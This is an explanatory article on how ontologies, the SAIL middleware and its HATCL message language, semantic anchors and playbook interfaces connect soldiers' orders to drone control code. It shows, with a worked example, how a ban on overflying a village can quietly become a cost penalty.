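# Shared ontologies in military human-machine teaming: relating operators' concepts to machine representations

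## What is an ontology, and why put one between a soldier and a machine?

In computing, an ontology is a set of defined terms and relations for some domain, in a form that people can read and software can process. Computer scientists borrowed the word from the branch of philosophy that studies what exists, but their ontologies cover only the things a program has to deal with. Ontologies are common outside the military. Beverley and Tolk (2025), in *Ontology Enabled Hybrid Modeling and Simulation*, count more than 700 open-source projects that build on a single general-purpose ontology, in fields from biology and manufacturing to defence and intelligence. Armed forces and their researchers also use ontologies for the narrower purpose of connecting what a soldier means by an order with what a partly autonomous machine can carry out.

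Suppose a company commander tells a platoon leader to "secure the area" around a bridge outside a village. The platoon leader will understand that the order includes tasks the commander didn't state. She will find out who is there, search the buildings that overlook the bridge, post soldiers on the approaches, keep the villagers safe and stay until someone tells her to leave. She also knows roughly where "the area" ends, because she knows the bridge is needed for a supply convoy at dawn.

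Now suppose the commander gives the same three words to a small surveillance drone. Its flight software cannot act on them. It needs a polygon given as a list of coordinates, a minimum and maximum altitude, and a setting for whether altitude is measured from the ground or from sea level. It also needs a rule for where to point the camera and how often to revisit each spot, a list of object types to report, and a stopping condition, such as the battery falling to 25 per cent, forty minutes passing, or a recall signal arriving.

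Somebody has to translate the words "secure", "area" and "village" into the numbers a drone uses. A patient operator with one drone can do this by drawing on a map. With an ontology, people do part of that work before the mission. They write out what each term covers and how the terms relate, and engineers then link the terms to the drone's variables and functions.

### Five statements about a drone and a village

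A very small ontology could consist of the five statements below. Aldra is an invented village and D7 an invented drone.

| Statement | In logical notation |
| --- | --- |
| Every drone is an aircraft. | Drone ⊑ Aircraft |
| D7 is a drone. | Drone(D7) |
| Aldra is a village. | Village(Aldra) |
| Any aircraft that flies over a village breaks the no-fly rule. | Aircraft ⊓ ∃fliesOver.Village ⊑ RuleBreaker |
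| D7 flies over Aldra. | fliesOver(D7, Aldra) |

(Read ⊑ as "is a kind of", ⊓ as "and", and ∃ as "some". The fourth line then covers anything that is an aircraft and flies over some village.)

A class is a kind of thing, such as drone, aircraft, village or rule-breaker. An instance is a particular thing that belongs to a class, such as D7 or Aldra. A relation links one thing to another, as "flies over" links D7 to Aldra. An axiom is a statement that the ontology's designers assert as true. All five lines are axioms, both the general ones about drones and villages and the particular ones about D7.

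Ontology developers usually write such statements in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. OWL builds on an older format that stores data as three-part statements of subject, predicate and object ("D7, flies over, Aldra"). OWL adds a vocabulary for logic, so that a developer can state, for example, that two classes have no members in common.

A reasoner is software that derives the consequences of an ontology's statements and reports contradictions among them. From the five lines above, a reasoner will derive that D7 is an aircraft and that D7 breaks the no-fly rule, though nobody typed in either fact. If we add two lines, "no cleared aircraft breaks the no-fly rule" and "D7 is a cleared aircraft", the reasoner will report that the seven statements cannot all be true.

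The contradiction does not show which of the conflicting statements is wrong. Someone may have cleared D7 by mistake, or the navigation system may have the drone's position wrong. The contradiction also does not stop the drone unless an engineer has written separate code that acts on it. And the machine has to determine whether "D7 flies over Aldra" is true from a satellite-derived position and a map. This requires what researchers call symbol grounding, the linking of a term to the perceptions, data or actions that give it effect in a machine.

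Beverley and Tolk describe OWL 2, the current version, as decidable, which means that a reasoner can always reach an answer eventually. Strictly, this holds only for the restricted form of the language that reasoners accept. Even then, reaching an answer may take too long for an aircraft in flight.

A glossary might define "drone" as "an aircraft that flies without a pilot on board", which helps a human reader, but to a program the word "aircraft" in that entry is only a string of eight letters. Ontology engineers often write definitions in the same form, which Beverley and Tolk give as "is a B that Cs". In an ontology, however, "aircraft" refers to another class, and software can follow that reference to apply every axiom about aircraft to drones as well.

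A database schema is closer to an ontology. It specifies which tables exist, which columns they have and what type of value goes in each. But it differs from an OWL ontology in how it handles missing information. If a database requires every drone to have a named operator, it rejects drone D7's record until someone fills in a name. An OWL reasoner that has the axiom "every drone has an operator", but no name for D7's operator, reports no error and infers that D7 has some unidentified operator.

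The same goes for the village. If we delete the fifth statement and query a database for drones over villages, it returns an empty list, which most programs will treat as "none". An OWL reasoner derives neither that D7 is over a village nor that it isn't. Logicians call the database's approach the closed-world assumption and OWL's the open-world assumption. For a no-fly rule, the open-world reading better reflects what is known, but it is awkward because whoever releases the drone wants a yes or a no. Engineers can get round this with a companion language such as the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), which lets software check that the required entries are there.

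### What a team of people and machines requires

A soldier can fly a drone by joystick without an ontology. The case for one depends on armed forces wanting what they call human-machine teaming, in which people and partly autonomous machines work interdependently towards a common task. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey with co-authors from the US Army Research Laboratory, rates teaming higher on collaboration than human-machine interaction, in which a person operates a machine through an interface. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, draws a more useful contrast. In interaction, a person pushes buttons and reads dials, and the machine has a small set of possible responses. Neither side faces much uncertainty, so they have little to negotiate.

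Teaming brings the uncertainty back. The article's case is the Australian Army's "hyper-teaming" project, which combines air and ground robots for surveillance and reconnaissance. The robots look for targets in an area of interest and report to their human teammates. People decide the order of movement, the means of communication and the surveillance priorities, but a robot with enough autonomy may depart from the order of movement when its surroundings change. To depart from an order acceptably, a machine needs some representation of the order's purpose and of what it prohibits.

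Researchers usually name three requirements for a team of this kind: common ground, interpredictability and directability.

Common ground is what team members know or believe, and know that they share. People build and repair it mostly by talking. If the drone's map ends the village of Aldra at the last house but the platoon leader includes the orchards, the two lack common ground about where the village ends, and she may not find out until the drone is over the orchards. Interpredictability means that each member can predict the others' next moves well enough to plan its own. The platoon leader should be able to tell that the drone will go around the north side of Aldra, and the drone's planning software needs an estimate of where her patrol will be when it does. Directability means that members can redirect one another as priorities change, as when the platoon leader reassigns the drone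 from the bridge to the road.

An ontology helps more with some of these than with others. It can set a single definition of the village for everyone. It makes prediction easier if, for example, the definition of "overwatch" lists what a machine on overwatch may do, and it gives the operator words the software will accept for changing the plan. It can't by itself supply the second half of common ground, which is knowing that the understanding is shared. The platoon leader and the drone may both be using the same definition of "village" without her knowing it.

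Two more terms come up often in this literature. Transparency is the degree to which an operator can tell what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. A shared mental model is a team's common understanding of its work. Chen and colleagues divide it into a task model, which covers goals and processes, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. The machine's part of the shared model is a data structure, so "mental" does not literally describe it.

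### Qualitative goals and quantitative goals

*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* rejects the "shared" or "common" goal that many definitions of teaming mention, on the grounds that humans and machines have goals of categorically different kinds. This difference helps explain why something has to stand between the soldier and the machine. Human decision-makers, both developers and operators, set an overall goal for the whole system. People then translate this goal into objective functions and reward functions, formulas that score outcomes, and the machine optimises the score. The soldier meanwhile pursues an operational goal. Because the human's goal is "largely qualitative" and the machine's is "necessarily quantitative", the two can at most be "aligned", so that pursuing both serves the system's goal.

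Here is how that might go for "secure the area". A developer divides the area into N squares and has the drone maximise its coverage:

C = (squares observed in the last five minutes) / N

This formula is sensible, but a drone could keep C at its maximum of 1 all night while a man with a rifle walks up to the bridge, because a square with a gunman in it still counts as observed. The developer can add a term for detecting people and another that penalises noise over houses, but each new term needs a weight, such as the number of unobserved squares that would be as bad as waking one household. The platoon leader could probably say whether she would rather leave some squares unobserved or wake a household on a given night, but she couldn't express that preference as a number of squares.

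"Necessarily quantitative" somewhat overstates the point, because some planning software works towards a condition that is simply true or false, such as "the drone is on its landing pad", with no score to maximise. But the software still has to evaluate that condition from data, and "the area is secure" doesn't specify anything it can check. So a gap remains, though it is more between what a person can judge and what a program can compute than between words and numbers.

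Statements in an ontology can be qualitative, like the officer's, and still exact enough for a program to use. One example is "a secured area has an observer on every approach". An officer can read this and object to it ("what about the river?"), and a reasoner can derive consequences from it. Without such a statement, the working interpretation of "secure" is set by the weights in a formula, which a developer chose months earlier and the platoon leader will never see.

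The drawback is that somebody must anticipate, in writing, distinctions that officers normally settle on the spot. An engineer also still has to tie "approach" and "observer" to the numbers in the drone's map and camera data.

### Three kinds of interoperability

Interoperability is the ability of systems, organisations or people to exchange information and make meaningful use of it. Beverley and Tolk distinguish human-human, human-machine and machine-machine interoperability. The distinction matters for judging military ontologies because an ontology can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

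Human-human interoperability is agreement in understanding between people, typically between domain experts and the engineers who have to model the domain. One way to reach it is to write competency questions, which are plain-language questions that the finished ontology must be able to answer. For the bridge, one might be "which approaches has nobody watched in the last ten minutes?" If the officer and the engineer disagree about what would count as an answer, they have found the problem while it is still easy to fix. Such disagreements extend beyond tactical vocabulary. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate it with narrower terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" systems.

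The platoon leader depends on human-machine interoperability, the ability of a computer system to interpret and act on descriptions that people understand. To achieve it, ontology engineers usually arrange terms in layers, with very general terms such as "object", "process" and "role" at the top, terms shared by several fields in the middle, and specialised terms such as "no-fly zone" at the bottom.

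In machine-machine interoperability, autonomous systems exchange and use information with no person involved, and the ontology serves as a contract between components built by different teams. Beverley and Tolk give the example of the word "target". One ontology may require every target to have material parts, while another may use the word more loosely, for example for a radio frequency that someone wants to jam. If the definitions in both ontologies state this difference, software can distinguish the two kinds of target despite the shared label.

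Two drones could exchange the message "area secured" without error while using a definition of "secured" that no infantry officer would accept. A demonstration that an ontology let equipment from several manufacturers exchange data is therefore good evidence of machine-machine interoperability, but very weak evidence that the machines' terms mean what the operator understands by them.

### What US policy requires of the interface

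In the United States, policy on autonomous weapons requires some of this. The governing document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and ordered annual reviews after that. The requirements below come from the January 2023 text, which was still the version on the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, in mid-August 2026.

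Its central demand is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requires a person to assess the situation and decide to use the weapon, which may then act on its own. It does not require manual control of the weapon or a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains. Much of the judgment may therefore come before launch, when the operator can only predict how the machine will behave. If she is wrong about what the machine's "village" covers, she may launch the weapon on the basis of a wrong prediction.

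For the interface between people and machines, the Department of Defense sets three requirements:

- Trained operators must readily understand it, for instance because it clearly indicates which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform.
- It must provide transparent feedback on system status.
- It must provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions.

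The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required "traceable" feedback on system status, and the 2023 version requires "transparent" feedback. Under either wording, status feedback falls short of full transparency, because a display that reads "tracking, battery 60 per cent" shows what a machine is doing but not why. Another clause of the 2023 text goes further and calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, though those personnel could well be engineers at a test range rather than the operator in the field.

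The coming version may emphasize correction more. NSPM-11 calls for AI systems that are steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition is close to directability, with some transparency added.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so these interface rules don't cover the drone over the bridge if it carries only a camera. If it carries a munition, they apply, and so does a clause about limits, which comes closest to addressing the problem with "secure the area". Under that clause, testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon system will complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other relevant constraints, consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A system that can't do so must end the engagement or get further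 input from the operator. A clock and a polygon can represent the time frame and the area. The system can follow the other constraints only if its software represents them too. For "do not fire near the village", the software needs a representation of the village with the same boundary the commander has in mind.

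## How does an operator's instruction reach the machine's control code?

An operator's instruction passes through several programs before it changes what a drone does. TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, has published a design that covers the whole path, called the Social Artificial Intelligence Layer, or SAIL (Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, 2019). SAIL is middleware, software that carries data between other programs. It is based on the idea that engineers can add teamwork to an autonomous machine without changing what the machine can already do.

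A SAIL system places social AI modules between people and task-oriented AI, the software that does the job itself. In a surveillance drone, this software includes route planning, object detection and video streaming. One social AI module might work out whether a sighting is worth interrupting a busy commander for. Another translates high-level commands into commands that the task software can process. Van Diggelen and colleagues give "secure the area" as an example of a high-level command.

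SAIL places no constraints on how any of these components works internally. They only have to exchange messages in a common language, HATCL (Human-Agent Team Communication Language), so a lot depends on that language. Its designers set four requirements for it:

- It has to work at the levels of abstraction that people and machines use. People make sense of a machine by attributing goals, beliefs and intentions to it, so the language needs terms for these. If the machine's software picks actions by maximising an expected reward, the language needs terms for actions and rewards too.
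- It has to allow "soft directives", instructions that the receiving machine's software can query or decline.
- It has to let people specify unambiguous work agreements. A work agreement is an explicit obligation or prohibition that one team member accepts towards another.
- It has to allow symbol grounding in machines with very different software inside.

The case for soft directives, even in an army, is that a drone's software sometimes has data the commander lacks. Suppose a commander orders a drone back to the command post. Its battery may be too low for the trip, the route may lead through hostile fire, or an earlier order to photograph something may still be unfinished. Van Diggelen and colleagues want the software to report the problem or propose an alternative, rather than have the drone try and fail. They concede that nobody has yet defined exactly what a soft directive means.

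### From speech to message

One of the sample work agreements in the SAIL design prohibits UAV 3, a drone, from flying above a village. Let the village be Aldra, and suppose the platoon leader says into a microphone, "UAV 3 must not fly above the village." Speech recognition produces text, and a social AI module turns the text into a HATCL message. Every HATCL message has nine fields. Here they are for this order, with invented values:

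| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Performative | Propose |
| Sender | PlatoonLeader |
| Receiver | UAV3 |
| In-reply-to | (empty) |
| Content | Prohibition: UAV3, fly above, Aldra |
| Protocol | Propose |
| Ontology | military_ontology |
| Message-ID | msg41 |
| Conversation-ID | cnv7 |

Most of these fields only help to route the message, but the performative records what the sender is trying to do with the words, which philosophers of language call illocutionary force. "UAV 3, flying above Aldra" could be the content of a report, a question or a ban, and the software has to treat the three differently.

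HATCL has ten performatives. A sender uses Inform to supply information, Query to ask for it once, and Subscribe to ask for every update on a topic. Request is for asking that a task be done. Propose puts forward a work agreement, which the receiver answers with Accept or Reject, and Cancel ends an agreement already in place. Understood and Not understood are replies to an Inform message.

Van Diggelen and colleagues define many of these acts by the obligations they create. In one example, a team member who accepts the message becomes obliged to send back a certain type of information immediately. They classify this example as an Inform, though by their own definitions it looks more like a Query. Software can therefore treat a question and a standing order the same way, as obligations that last for different lengths of time.

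The Ontology field names the vocabulary that the receiver should use to parse the content. SAIL's ontology has two levels. The general level has terms such as Actor, Plan, Goal and Action, and is the same for every application. The domain level adds the tasks, actors and plans of one domain. In the message above, UAV 3 is an Actor and flying above something is an Action, while "village" belongs to the domain level. Because the general level is shared, engineers can write the code that handles prohibitions once and reuse it for underwater vehicles hunting mines or a ground robot helping a soldier search a house, two of the other cases that the TNO group analysed. But somebody still has to specify where Aldra ends, because the general level does not define that boundary.

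### Agreements that a machine can turn down

A work agreement has a debtor, a creditor to whom the debtor owes something, a condition that activates the agreement, and a statement of what the debtor must then do or not do. For Aldra, the debtor is UAV 3, the creditor is the platoon leader, the condition is that UAV 3 is in the air, and the requirement is that UAV 3 must not fly above the village.

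The agreement begins as a proposal, which the receiver can accept or reject. Accepting it binds the receiver, but the receiver doesn't have to act until the activating condition becomes true. The agreement is then satisfied if the receiver does its part before the deadline and violated if it doesn't. The parties can also cancel the agreement, unless an overarching rule prevents it.

This life cycle fits obligations better than prohibitions. Another sample agreement obliges a ground robot, UGV 2, to notify its human teammate when it detects a potentially hostile target. The robot fulfills that duty once it sends the notification. A ban on flying above Aldra is satisfied only when the mission ends without UAV 3 having flown there, and the drone can violate it at any time before then. So a program must monitor the drone's position for the whole flight, or the ban will never enter the diagram's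 "violated" state.

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe acceptance of a work agreement as completely voluntary. For software, that can only mean that a developer has written conditions under which it returns Reject. This makes sense for "fly back to the command post", but much less for rules of engagement, the current plan or military doctrine, which they say a work agreement can also express, because no commander wants a drone's software to reject those.

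The design has two ways around this. One is to use policies, which apply to a whole set of actors as laws do, whereas work agreements are more like contracts. The other is to have an engineer configure fixed agreements in advance in SAIL's development environment. If the village ban protects civilians, it should probably be a policy or a fixed agreement. If it only keeps the drone out of the way of a patrol, a proposal is enough, and a Reject with a reason ("the only route to the bridge crosses Aldra") would be useful to the platoon leader.

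### Two ways to forbid a left turn

The steps described so far only exchange messages in a data format. UAV 3's software can return Accept and still send the drone over Aldra, because those messages have not changed any variable in its flight code.

SAIL's answer is the semantic anchor, a piece of code that links a term in the shared ontology to a variable or function in one particular machine. It sits inside the machine's own software. Van Diggelen and colleagues explain it with a very simple robot, which repeats a loop forever: turn left, turn right, move straight. A human teammate wants to prohibit left turns, and the loop has no place where such a prohibition could take hold. So a developer edits it:

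```
repeat
    if tl_permitted then turn_left
    turn_right
    move_straight
until false
```

The anchor then maps the work agreement onto the new true/false variable:

```
prohibited(turn_left) -> tl_permitted = false
```

This anchor is about as clear as one can be, because the prohibition has its own true-or-false variable and the robot cannot execute that line of code while the variable is false. But someone has to edit the control code, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of adding teamwork without changing the machine.

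It also shows that an anchor can be exactly right and still not give the operator what she wanted. If every turn is 90 degrees, the left and right turns in the original loop cancel out, and the robot travels in a straight line. With left turns disabled, it turns right before each move, so it drives round the same square until its battery dies. The robot never violates the agreement, but whoever proposed it probably wanted the robot to reach a destination.

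Now suppose the robot's software has no separate action for turning left. It has a map that gives every position on the ground a desirability value, and the robot moves towards the more desirable positions. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that the anchor for the same agreement could set a low desirability on the coordinates to the robot's left. This takes more work than setting a variable once, because those coordinates change whenever the robot turns, and the anchor would have to rewrite the map each time.

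They present the map as a second way to realise the same anchor, and the operator's message is identical in both cases, but the effects differ. The true/false guard removes an option, while a low value on the map only makes it unattractive, so the robot will still take it if everything else is worse.

### The village on a cost map

For UAV 3, the guard version might look like this, where a "leg" is the stretch between two waypoints:

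```
prohibited(fly_above, Aldra) -> aldra_permitted = false

if crosses(next_leg, aldra_boundary) and not aldra_permitted
    then discard next_leg and report "no permitted leg"
```

The map version would lower the desirability of every square inside Aldra's boundary. Route planners more often use costs, which are desirability with the sign reversed, and pick the route with the lowest total cost. In that case, the anchor adds a penalty to the cost of each village square.

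The SAIL design gives no values for this, so the numbers below are invented. Aldra is between the drone and the bridge.

| Route | Flying cost | Village penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight over Aldra | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Around Aldra | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The planner picks 130, so the drone crosses the village. Nothing has malfunctioned. The speech recognition was right, the message was well formed, the software returned Accept, the anchor ran, and the planner found the route with the lowest total. The prohibition became a preference only at the last step, where the platoon leader can't see the change.

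The drone crosses the village whenever the penalty is smaller than the difference between the two routes' totals before the penalty, which here is 150 − 100 = 50. Raising the penalty to 60 brings the direct route's total to 160, so the drone goes around. If the patrol closes some airspace to the north an hour later and the detour's total rises to 180, the drone crosses again, even though the penalty hasn't changed. The problem is worse if the map stores penalties square by square. If the original penalty of 30 is spread over ten squares at 3 each, a route that crosses only two squares at the edge of the village adds just 6 to its total.

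An engineer could set the penalty so high that entering Aldra counts for more than the longest flight the battery allows. The planner would then choose any detour the drone can fly over a route that crosses the village. But if every route crosses the village, this kind of planner will still return the one with the lowest total, however large the finite penalty. A prohibition sometimes requires the answer "no route", and to get it the engineer has to delete the village squares from the map or mark them as impassable.

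A hard ban also causes a problem if UAV 3 is already above Aldra when the order arrives. Every route out begins with a violation, so a planner that rules out all such routes will return nothing. Someone has to write an exception that allows the UAV to leave.

Some instructions are preferences, and a penalty is the right tool for those. "Try not to wake the village", for example, ought to give way if the drone would otherwise be stranded with a flat battery. The map anchor is a problem because the platoon leader said "must not", and her message has no field that controls which kind of anchor the order will end up in.

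### Keeping the ban hard

Recent drone designs show how to keep a prohibition from being treated as a preference. They use a large language model (a program trained on text that can produce text and code) in place of SAIL's interpretation module.

Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, have the model translate a written instruction into signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and during which period. Take the costs in the table as seconds of flying time, and suppose the platoon leader also wants UAV 3 at the bridge within 120 seconds. The specification would be roughly:

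F[0,120] atBridge ∧ G ¬overAldra

(Read F as "at some time in this period", G as "at every time", ∧ as "and" and ¬ as "not".)

No route satisfies both the ban and the deadline. The direct route takes 100 seconds but breaks the ban, and the detour takes 150 seconds and misses the deadline. In the design by Ping and colleagues, the route solver identifies which requirements conflict, and the language model then selects which to relax. It can loosen time limits and task conditions but not safety constraints, which include no-fly zones. So the deadline moves to 150 seconds and the drone goes around Aldra, whereas the penalty map would have sent it across. Ping and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on real drones. The protection covers only requirements classed as safety constraints, so if "not above the village" is translated as an ordinary task condition, the repair step can loosen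 it.

In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) put the guard in a separate program. A language model writes the complete plan in one pass, as a list of calls to fixed tools such as "take off to 5 metres" and "move forward 3 metres". The guard, a purely geometric check, then examines each motion command before it reaches the autopilot. If a command would take the drone outside the permitted area, the guard aborts it and returns a failure report so that the language model can replan. This is close to SAIL's Reject with a reason. If a requested height is outside the permitted band, however, the guard replaces it with one inside the band, so an operator who asks for 200 metres may get a drone flying at the height limit.

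*PEACE* limits the permitted area with a fence around the take-off point, which wouldn't protect a village inside it without an added rule. The evidence is also preliminary, since it comes from 108 written prompts, eight of them about safety violations, run only in simulation and with no quantitative benchmark. The most reliable plans came from instructions in which each number maps onto one argument of one tool, such as a waypoint or a height. The platoon leader's order to "secure the area" contains no numbers to map onto a tool's arguments.

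Language models have made the upper half of the path much easier to build. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes how a model given only a description of a drone's commands can turn "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoints, with no training for that task. One system in the review, TypeFly, limits the model to a small drone language with primitives such as take off, move, rotate and sense, which cuts the time to generate a program to under half a second. In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025), the model only extracts departure points, destinations and mission details from what the pilot says, and ordinary planning software does the rest.

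The lower half of the path still depends on code that an engineer wrote to connect terms such as "move" or "forward" to the flight controller. A fixed list of tools works much like a small ontology whose terms are already anchored, and the language model can only choose among the terms on the list. If none of them means "never enter this polygon", translating the order fluently won't add one.

### From the drone's variables to the operator's screen

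Information also has to travel upwards, from the machine to the operator. A semantic anchor can do this too, by turning a low-level variable into something more abstract. Haije, van der Waa and Veltman (2021) describe one upward message in full in *Connecting AI and HMT innovations*, a TNO memo on a later version of SAIL. When a robot's camera software detects something, the robot's side sends a DetectionInform message, which always contains a label, a confidence value, an image and a detection number. SAIL translates the message into terms the operator uses, and her interface displays it.

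Suppose the camera software on UAV 3 produces the label "person", a confidence of 0.62, an image and the number 118 (all invented). The platoon leader might see a picture with the words "UAV 3 has found a person". If the display omits the 0.62, she can't tell this from a detection at 0.98. If she asks where the person is, the system can't answer from this message, because position isn't among its four items. Haije and colleagues mention this case as a drawback, because a developer who wants the position has to get the message type changed or define another.

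Translation can also add information that was not in the data. The memo's example begins with a robot that "has detected a terrorist". Camera software can identify a person and perhaps a rifle, but a camera doesn't record affiliation or intent, which determine whether the person is a terrorist. If an ontology links the label "armed person" to the operator's word "terrorist", the robot will report every armed person it detects as a terrorist, based on a decision somebody made months earlier. The operator can object by using a Propose message to correct a label, for instance from "human" to "doll".

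For the village ban, the map anchor provides very little information to send back to the platoon leader. The planner ends with a total of 130, which doesn't show that the route violates the ban. An engineer would have to write a separate check that compares the planned route with Aldra's boundary and warns the platoon leader with an Inform message before the drone gets there. That check needs its own copy of the boundary, which must match the map's copy.

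Other groups have built the upward path without a message language. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, describe a system of emergency-response drones that relies on runtime models, which are data structures that update when a drone's state changes and alter the drone's behaviour when someone edits them. They argue that operators need continually updated views because a snapshot is out of date within seconds, while a person is still making sense of it. Translation is still needed, since someone has to choose which of the drone's variables the model will mirror and what to call them on the screen.

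### What the drone-swarm prototype showed

Van Diggelen and colleagues built a prototype around the defence of a military compound. A swarm of drones, simulated in the Gazebo robot simulator, scans the surroundings for suspicious activity. The base commander communicates with the swarm through an avatar that responds to speech, typed messages and touch. The prototype also includes the work agreement mechanism.

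Most of the description concerns what the drones should report and when. An anchor publishes each event as a HATCL message. One social module scores the event's relevance, ranking a potentially hostile contact above a friendly civilian and giving a high rank to anything the commander has asked about. Another module estimates how busy the commander is and what he or she already knows. A third uses both results to choose between a text message, a voice message and silence. The system follows management by exception, alerting the commander to problems and otherwise showing little more than the avatar on the screens. When a drone finds a suspicious contact, camera feeds open so that the commander and the system can classify it together, and they close again once the matter is settled.

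The prototype shows that the parts can run together, including task software that the team had not designed specifically for this interface. The team demonstrated it in simulation, but did not compare the same swarm with and without SAIL or measure whether commanders understood the drones better or caught more errors. Van Diggelen and colleagues list methods for validating such systems as future work.

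Management by exception also fits badly with the map anchor. The commander is alerted to a problem only if a program classifies it as one. The route planner treats a crossing at a cost of 130 as the best route rather than a problem, so the screens could show no warning while UAV 3 flies over Aldra. This follows from combining the two parts of the design, but the demonstration did not set out to test it.

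Van Diggelen and colleagues also say that an operator and a machine can communicate only the kinds of information that an engineer can anchor in the machine. A HATCL term corresponds to one entity, such as a village or a left turn, and is easy to anchor when the machine has a single variable for that entity. A neural network represents an entity as a pattern of activity across many elements, and each element takes part in many patterns. No single variable stands for "village", so the anchor has no obvious place to attach. The researchers say that anchoring can then become very difficult or even impossible, and in 2019 they called the mapping from HATCL to neural networks an open question.

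### From 2019 to 2026

By December 2021, according to Haije and colleagues, TNO could no longer maintain SAIL's original code, and a team had rebuilt the software from scratch in Python. The team had also learned that making every social module generic from the start is extremely difficult and slow. The new version began smaller, as a central server that translates messages between people's interfaces and machines, with an added ontology for delegating tasks.

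The 2021 version also takes a more practical view of anchors. An army buys robots from several manufacturers and can't expect to rewrite their control loops. Instead, the army and the manufacturer agree on which anchors the machine needs, and an anchor will usually work through the machine's existing API, the set of commands it offers to other programs. Information-sharing anchors read and adjust what the machine has stored, and delegation anchors assign it tasks, goals and constraints. Nobody has to alter the machine's internal code, but an anchor can only be as strict as the API allows. If the API accepts route penalties but has no command for closing an area, the village ban will become a penalty.

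In an example from Haije and colleagues, an operator tells a robot to search a street safely. The robot has no representation of "safely", but it may have a setting that keeps it at least one metre from any vehicle, and SAIL can translate the word into that setting. A soldier who says "safely" in a hostile street is probably also thinking about windows, civilians and wires across the road, so the one-metre rule covers at most part of what the soldier means.

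The server automatically checks each message's vocabulary. If a message contains a concept outside the shared ontology, or one the server can't translate for the receiver, the server replies Not understood without forwarding the message, which saves bandwidth. This catches missing terms, but "safely" and "village" would both pass because both have a translation. An Understood reply likewise confirms only that the receiver processed the message, not that it attached the same meaning to it.

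Much of the 2019 vision had not yet been built. The memo's list of social functions still to come includes a module for specifying work agreements, which was the core of the original design, and traceability, which means tracing a machine's action back to the messages and detections that led to it. The receiver of a proposal could not yet answer with a counter-proposal. The researchers had not tested in practice whether social modules plug in as intended. Everything ran through a single server, so a failure there would cut off the whole human-machine team.

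The ideas have lasted better than the code. TRADR (2018), a European rescue-robot project, combined an ontology with working agreements so that its software could track which team member had which task. Leijnse (2021), in *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, a thesis jointly supervised by TNO, applied work agreements to teams of first responders and software agents. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (September 2026) still recommended setting work agreements in advance to control how much a machine reports and how freely it acts when time is short. Their guidelines come from a literature review and two expert workshops, so they show that specialists still find the concept useful, but they don't test a working system.

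That gap is common in the field. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025) complain of a disconnect between research on human-machine teaming and its real-world applications. Manual work also remains at the command end of the path. Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) write in *How a machine can understand the command intent* that people still have to program the commander's intent by hand for AI systems that test plans in a simulated war game.

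TNO's current work is closer to the question about neural networks that SAIL left open. In the *Time setter story* (2026), Anthia Solaki, a senior scientist in human-machine teaming at TNO, describes combining the pattern recognition of neural networks with logical reasoning. She argues against relying on language models alone because, when a task requires reasoning about what other people know or believe, a slight change in the wording can change the output dramatically.

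## How are missions, roles and team manoeuvres defined so that both sides can use them?

The village ban concerned one drone and one action, but most of what a commander wants from a team requires several machines to do different things at once, and she has no time to dictate each part. She can instead call a play, which is a named, reusable plan that assigns roles and actions to the members of a team. A quarterback does the same when he calls out a short name and the other ten players know what to do because they have learned what it stands for.

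### Calling a play

*A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applied the idea to uncrewed combat aircraft. At the time, each drone over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people to control it in flight. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted one person to control five or more aircraft, and the research was part of that programme.

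Their system centres on a shared task model, a tree of tasks that the operator and the planning software both use. The top task, "Perform mission", splits into air patrol, air attack and ground attack. A ground attack must include ingress (the flight in), the attack itself and egress (the flight out). It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defences, for which the tree lists three methods: artillery, a decoy or a supporting attack. The operator picks tasks from the tree. The planner then fills in whatever the operator leaves open, or reports that no workable plan exists.

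To call a play, the operator activates the label of a task somewhere in the middle of the tree. If she calls "Reconnoiter" and specifies an area, for example, she authorises the aircraft to carry out any variation of the tasks below that label, by any path and at any speed. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this makes delegation faster but control coarser. If the platoon leader calls "Reconnoiter" for the bridge, she also authorises the route over Aldra, unless the tree or her call rules it out.

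Operators and software don't need the same level of detail. An operator may never want to go lower than "move to position", while the software has to work down to the wing flaps. Miller and colleagues give the example of a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second. A commander could in principle plan this before take-off, but the plan would be out of date long before the pilots left the ground. The shared vocabulary therefore only has to cover the upper part of the task tree.

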